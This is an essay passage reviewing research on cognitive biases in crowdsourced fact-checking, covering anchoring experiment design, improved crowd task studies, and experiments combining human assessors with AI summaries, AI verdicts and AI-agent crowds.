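The review ends by proposing an experiment. Researchers would divide assessors into two groups and show both groups a piece of information, the anchor, before each judgement. Only one group would have to revise its scores before submitting them. The researchers would then compare how strongly the anchor influenced each group's scores.

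The design as described doesn't specify whether the anchor should be high or low, and it needs both. In an invented example, assessors score a statement from 0 (false) to 5 (true), and experts have given it 2. The high anchor is a note that an earlier reader gave the statement 5, and the low anchor is the same note with a score of 0.

| Group | Mean score, high anchor | Mean score, low anchor | Gap |
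|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Revision, first possible result | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Revision, second possible result | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If the researchers used only the high anchor, they would see the mean score fall from 3.2 to 2.7 and conclude that revision reduces anchoring. They need the low anchor to check that conclusion. In the first result, revision brings the two means closer together, so the anchor matters less. In the second, revision lowers every score by half a point and the gap stays at 1.6, so the assessors have become harsher but anchor as much as before.

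The average judgement error would be misleading here. Without revision, the errors are 1.2 and −0.4, which average 0.4. In the first result, they are 0.7 and 0.1. The average is still 0.4, although anchoring, measured as the gap between the two errors, has fallen by more than half, from 1.6 to 0.6. In the second result, the errors are 0.7 and −0.9. The average moves closer to zero, to −0.1, but the gap is still 1.6, so anchoring has not changed. The researchers therefore have to measure the gap directly.

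Mussweiler and colleagues used this four-group design with the car experts. A fact-checking version would also need to give the group that doesn't revise the same amount of time, because people who revise spend longer on the task. Adding a third group that is asked for reasons against the anchor would test whether revision alone works as well as the method tested in the car study.

### A better task and a better crowd

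Some evidence on task design came soon after the review, in a study that Spina and his six co-authors on the review wrote with Eddy Maddalena. *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024), which appeared online in May 2024, examines why some crowds had judged truthfulness well and others badly. The team tried to improve on two of their own disappointing experiments, the one by Draws and colleagues and the 2021 study that had supplied its hypotheses.

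The researchers suspected that the old task had overwhelmed people. Each worker had judged eleven statements on nine scales, making 99 judgements, with the statement, the search engine and the scales on screen together. The new task had eight statements, two of them quality checks, and workers took it one step at a time: read the statement, search for evidence, choose a source, judge, and report confidence. They could revise earlier answers. The researchers also rewrote the instructions, dropped the reasoning tests and replaced the agree-or-disagree scale with PolitiFact's six levels. They allowed 20 minutes for the new task, whereas the pay rate for the old, longer one had implied about 17.

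They also recruited different workers, through Prolific, which has a better reputation for data quality than Amazon Mechanical Turk, and used 120 PolitiFact statements from 2022 instead of statements from 2007 to 2015. Of the 273 people who started, 200 finished. Ten workers judged each statement.

| Measure | 2021 study | Draws and colleagues | La Barbera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, true or false | 0.571 | 0.580 | 0.817 |
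| Agreement with experts | 0.204 | 0.065 | 0.681 |
| Agreement among workers | 0.089 | 0.040 | 0.219 |

Accuracy here is the share of statements for which the combined crowd score matched the experts' verdict of true or false, counting PolitiFact's three lower levels as false and its three higher levels as true. Guessing would give 0.5. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.627 for Draws and colleagues. The two agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

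The last row helps explain why combining workers' scores is worthwhile. Even the better workers disagreed considerably with one another, yet their average scores were close to the experts' ratings. La Barbera and colleagues drew random samples of one to ten workers for each statement and found that agreement with the experts rose with sample size and levelled off at around eight workers. The mean, the median and the most common answer had similar error rates, but the team preferred the mean because its results varied least among statements with the same expert rating.

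Democrats and independents reached an accuracy of about 0.76 and Republicans 0.65, all below the whole crowd's 0.82. La Barbera and colleagues take this as confirmation that diversity matters. The difference may partly reflect group size, since Republicans were 22% of the workers and supplied only about two of the ten judgements on a typical statement. A fair test would compare mixed and one-party groups of the same size.

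Two of the earlier signs of bias weakened in the new study, although it was not designed to measure cognitive biases. The new workers gave false statements lower scores than the old workers had, so they were less prone to the crowd's most consistent error. In both older experiments, workers agreed less with the experts where they were more confident, but in the new one they agreed slightly more. Overconfidence may therefore depend on who does the work and how the task is set up.

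The task, the workers and the statements all changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. La Barbera and colleagues have the impression that the quality of the workers mattered more than the design, and they call for further experiments to check. One way would be to give both the old and the new task to workers from both platforms, using the same statements throughout.

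## Fact-checking by people and AI, and how the review has been used

The workers in these experiments had a search engine but did all the judging themselves. Hybrid fact-checking gives part of the work to an AI system, which may find evidence, summarise it or propose a verdict. Soprano and colleagues wrote little about this. Only one of their 39 biases, automation bias, is about deferring to a machine, and only two of their 11 countermeasures concern the assessors' tools. In their pipeline, people make every judgement, so anyone designing a hybrid system has to work out how their advice applies.

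### The review's advice on AI

In a typical case of automation bias, an assessor reads the official figures and is about to correctly rate a statement false. Then a tool labels the statement "mostly true", and the assessor raises the rating because of it.

Soprano and colleagues advise requesters to tell assessors about any automatic system supporting their work, including an ordinary search engine, and suggest asking assessors to confirm or reject its output. Telling assessors about a system gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show them where the system is wrong. Asking them to confirm or reject each output makes them think about it, but they have already seen it by then, and it can anchor their judgment. An assessor who records a score before seeing the output can compare the two.

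The other measure is a search engine that the requester controls. Without one, a worker judging a PolitiFact statement could find PolitiFact's verdict and copy it. Soprano and colleagues suggest tuning the engine to limit the influence of particular sources and filtering out evidence that assessors should not consider. They do not tell requesters to hide every existing verdict.

Hiding earlier verdicts makes sense when a researcher wants to measure how well a crowd can judge, because copied answers would make the crowd look more accurate than it is. In a newsroom, hiding them would often be a mistake, because an earlier fact-check may contain useful sources. PolitiFact's editors consult their own past rulings. A newsroom could instead show assessors the earlier verdict after they have recorded a first score.

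Soprano and colleagues connect both measures to FactCheck.org as protection against automation bias. But FactCheck.org relied on human judgement, so it had little automation to defer to. Soprano and colleagues also hope their work will help developers build models that withstand biased training data. The pipeline could make new labels less biased, but they offer no method for correcting existing labels.

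### A hybrid design step by step

Suppose an AI system retrieves the evidence for a statement, five people judge the statement, and a program combines their scores. The table shows where the review's countermeasures would apply. It omits discussion among the five people because that would make their scores less independent.

| Step | Measures from the review | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
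| The AI finds and ranks evidence | Controlled search engine | Whether the AI has missed a source that would change the verdict |
| People read the evidence and judge | Telling them about the AI, random assignment, engagement, instructions, training, enough time, required evidence, revision | Whether they should see a verdict from the AI, and when |
| A program combines the scores | Several diverse assessors | Whether the AI gets a vote, and how much it counts |

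If the AI misses the official record, all five assessors work without that record and are likely to err in the same direction, even if their backgrounds vary. Having one or two of them search without the AI would give the requester a chance to notice the omission.

The timing of the AI's verdict matters. In an invented example, experts would score a statement 1 on a scale from 0 (false) to 5 (true), but the AI wrongly scores it 4. Five assessors working alone score it 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1, an average of 1.6. If the program counts the AI as a sixth assessor, the average rises to 2.0.

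If the assessors see the AI's score first and each moves halfway towards it, their scores become 2.5, 3, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, and the average including the AI is 3.0. The AI's mistake affects the average twice, through its own score and through its influence on the assessors' scores. If the AI had correctly given the statement 1, the same deference would have helped, producing an average of 1.25.

The requester doesn't know in advance whether the AI is right, but independent scores can show when it might be wrong. Four of the five assessors score the statement at least two points below the AI in the first version, compared with none in the second. The disagreement in the first version is a good reason to send the statement to an expert.

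Members of the Udine group have also proposed hybrids. La Barbera and Roitero, in *Combining human intelligence and machine learning for fact-checking*, outline a framework that alternates between AI, crowd workers and experts, because they consider existing methods too unreliable to run unsupervised. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fact-Checking*, describe a system by Zeng and colleagues that combines crowd data with a large language model, and call it the first hybrid of human insight and AI. Both designs have to keep human and machine errors separate.

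### Spina's position

In 2023, Spina and six colleagues argued that software can help people deal with misinformation but not replace them. They wanted experts, systems and non-experts such as crowd workers to collaborate closely, so that fact-checking could grow without losing quality or accountability. They also warned against taking control away from the experts, as happens with automation bias when a checker stops questioning the tool.

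Spina and colleagues based part of their case on local knowledge. At the end of 2022, only eight of the 122 verified members of the International Fact-Checking Network were in East Asia and Oceania. Health advice from the northern hemisphere can be wrong in Australia, where the flu season falls around June and July. An AI system that retrieves mostly northern sources could mislead an assessor who lacks local knowledge.

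Spina made a similar argument in a conference talk in June 2024, according to notes by the media researcher Axel Bruns (*Designing Better Fact-Checking Reports*, 2024). Bruns summarises Spina as saying that software can help to find statements worth checking, retrieve evidence, classify truthfulness and present the results, while people stay involved and non-experts can play a larger part.

The talk was mainly about presentation, including how a smart speaker might deliver a fact-check. Spina's team developed mock-up reports from a workshop and tested them on crowd workers. The results were related to the workers' age, trust in science, political leaning and past experience with misinformation. The review's pipeline stops once the scores are combined, so it doesn't cover how fact-checks are presented.

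### Crowd workers with AI summaries

Three of the review's authors and two Copenhagen researchers tested AI summaries of evidence in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They reused the 120 PolitiFact statements from the 2024 study by La Barbera and colleagues and recruited two groups of 100 American workers. Both groups saw a list of web pages with titles and short extracts. Clicking on a result opened the full page for one group and a summary by Llama 3 8B, a small language model, for the other. Five workers in each group judged each statement.

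| Measure | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements matching the expert's exact level | 31% | 31% |
| Mean absolute error, in steps on the six-level scale | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Judgements that were too favourable, out of 600 | 237 | 232 |
| Working time for 600 judgements | 23.7 hours | 20.5 hours |

The summaries allowed about 15% more judgements in the same number of hours, with no significant loss of accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean absolute error runs from −0.17 to 0.11, so any average loss is probably less than a fifth of a step.

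Matching the experts exactly on a six-level scale is difficult. When the ratings were reduced to true or false, the workers' average scores agreed with the experts on 94 of the 120 statements with full pages and 97 with summaries. The crowd still erred more often towards rating statements as true. With full pages, it rated 21 of the 60 false statements as true and five of the 60 true ones as false. With summaries, the figures were 19 and four.

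Workers who read summaries also agreed with one another significantly more, which Roitero and colleagues regard as an advantage. It may be one, but accuracy did not rise with agreement. This suggests that the workers' mistakes became more alike, so averaging their judgments would remove less of the error. The mistakes may have become more alike because a summary contains only selected points, whereas readers of a long page notice different things.

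The model's instructions, which called for text that was "socially unbiased and positive in nature", may also have affected the summaries. This is a standard precaution in a chatbot, but a positive summary of damning evidence could make a false statement look more truthful. The two groups made a similar number of overestimates, which suggests that any such effect was small on average.

About 85% of the workers in each group opened only one page per statement and never went past the first result. Whoever ranks the evidence therefore largely decides what the crowd reads, so control of the search engine matters more than its brief treatment in the review suggests. Roitero and colleagues do not report whether the workers knew that an AI had written the summaries, so the experiment doesn't test the advice to tell them.

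### Readers shown an AI verdict

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied how seeing an AI's opinion of a statement affects people. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. In each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks.

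ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks, shown automatically, did not significantly change it.

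This was partly because ChatGPT was often unsure about true headlines, where human checks helped most. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about nine points when it was unsure about them.

The participants knew that ChatGPT had written the checks, but its wrong verdicts still lowered their belief in true headlines. Telling people about an AI system therefore doesn't make them immune to its errors. The experiment didn't test whether telling them helps, because DeVerna and colleagues had no group that saw the same checks without knowing their source. They also didn't ask anyone to confirm or reject a verdict. The participants had no duty to investigate, so assessors looking for evidence might resist a wrong label better.

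Much stronger models have also replaced ChatGPT 3.5, and the later experiments with AI summaries and simulated crowds better show what AI can contribute. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people may check it less often and so be more likely to accept the mistakes that remain. Adding an explanation to the verdict may not prevent this, because people can find an explanation useful and still become overconfident.

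### Crowds made of AI agents

A requester could also replace the human crowd with AI. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) created 50 AI agents and told each to act as a person of a given age, gender, education and political outlook, using the profiles of workers in the study by La Barbera and colleagues. Each agent picked one web page as evidence for a statement, read a summary of the page by GPT-4o, a large model, and rated the statement. Ten agents judged each of 70 statements from 2022. The team repeated the experiment with three small language models.

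| Crowd | Accuracy, true or false | Accuracy, six levels | Agreement within the crowd, six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.585 | 0.867 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.885 | 0.471 | 0.945 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.900 | 0.428 | 0.907 |
| People | 0.885 | 0.471 | 0.258 |

Costabile and colleagues conclude that the agents outperformed people. Llama clearly did, making three errors when judging 70 statements as true or false, while people made eight. Gemma only equalled the human crowd on both scales, and Mistral did slightly better on one and worse on the other. The conditions also differed, since the agents read summaries written by a stronger model and the people read web pages.

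The agents may have had another advantage. PolitiFact published its verdicts on these statements before developers released any of the three models, so the models could have learned the verdicts in training. A controlled search engine, which can keep workers from finding verdicts online, can't solve this problem, but testing the agents on statements newer than their training data would.

Costabile and colleagues also report that the agents were less biased than people, using "bias" to mean differences in accuracy between demographic groups rather than the cognitive biases covered in the review. They found significant differences among people but none among agents. With Llama, however, agents playing Republicans were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those playing Democrats on the true-or-false scale. Among people, Democrats were 5.3 points more accurate than Republicans. With only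 50 agents, the 4.7-point gap is hard to distinguish from chance.

Comparing demographic groups also can't reveal an error that all the agents share. The precision and recall figures imply that seven of the Gemma crowd's eight mistakes were of the same kind, most likely false statements rated as true, while the human crowd's eight mistakes were split evenly between the two kinds. By this measure, Gemma's agents erred more consistently in one direction than the human crowd did, even though they varied little between demographic groups.

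The high agreement within each AI crowd is a sign of the same problem. Giving each agent the profile of a different imaginary person hardly changed the answers, so ten agents running on one model provide little more independent information than one. The profiles therefore don't supply the diversity that Soprano and colleagues recommend. Using different models might supply it, if the models make different mistakes.

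### Who has used the review

The review was first used in its authors' own work, as chapter 8 of Soprano's thesis. The next chapter covers the experiment by Draws and colleagues. Soprano defended the thesis in May 2023, before the review was in print, and replaced the draft chapter with the published text in 2025. The experiment came before the published list and covers only a few of its 39 biases, although the thesis presents the two chapters as identifying biases and then testing them.

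David La Barbera's doctoral thesis, completed in March 2025, also starts from the biases and the pipeline, then covers crowdsourcing, automatic fact-checking and ways of combining AI with crowd workers and experts. It examines bias in language models, which the review leaves out, and finds serious weaknesses in the usual methods of measuring the models' political leanings. Roitero and colleagues mention the review only in passing, as background on why crowd workers overestimate truthfulness.

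Researchers outside the group have been more critical of the review. In *Relevance theory for mapping cognitive biases in fact-checking*, Masotina, Musi and Yates (2024) call it the only work they know of on cognitive biases in the fact-checking process, but object that it is theoretical and does not examine professional practice. They think its countermeasures are mainly for researchers and non-experts. That criticism is fair for random assignment, but less so for required evidence or revision, which Soprano and colleagues recommend for a professional newsroom.

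Masotina and colleagues also reject the review's way of grouping biases. They argue that some of its tasks, such as opinion reporting, do not apply to fact-checking, and that it leaves out the task of choosing which statements to check. The second point matters for hybrid systems because finding statements worth checking is one of the jobs Spina would give to software. A tool that repeatedly overlooks one kind of statement would bias a newsroom's output even if its staff correctly judged every statement they received.

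Masotina and colleagues instead divide biases by what triggers them. Some arise when checkers try to save effort, for instance under time pressure, and others when checkers' beliefs affect what seems important. To explore this division, they searched the literature, observed 12 news practitioners in a simulated fact-check and surveyed 40 journalists and fact-checkers. Their hypotheses concern which biases occur and when in the reasoning they do, so the study responds to the review's call for evidence from practice but does not test the review's countermeasures.
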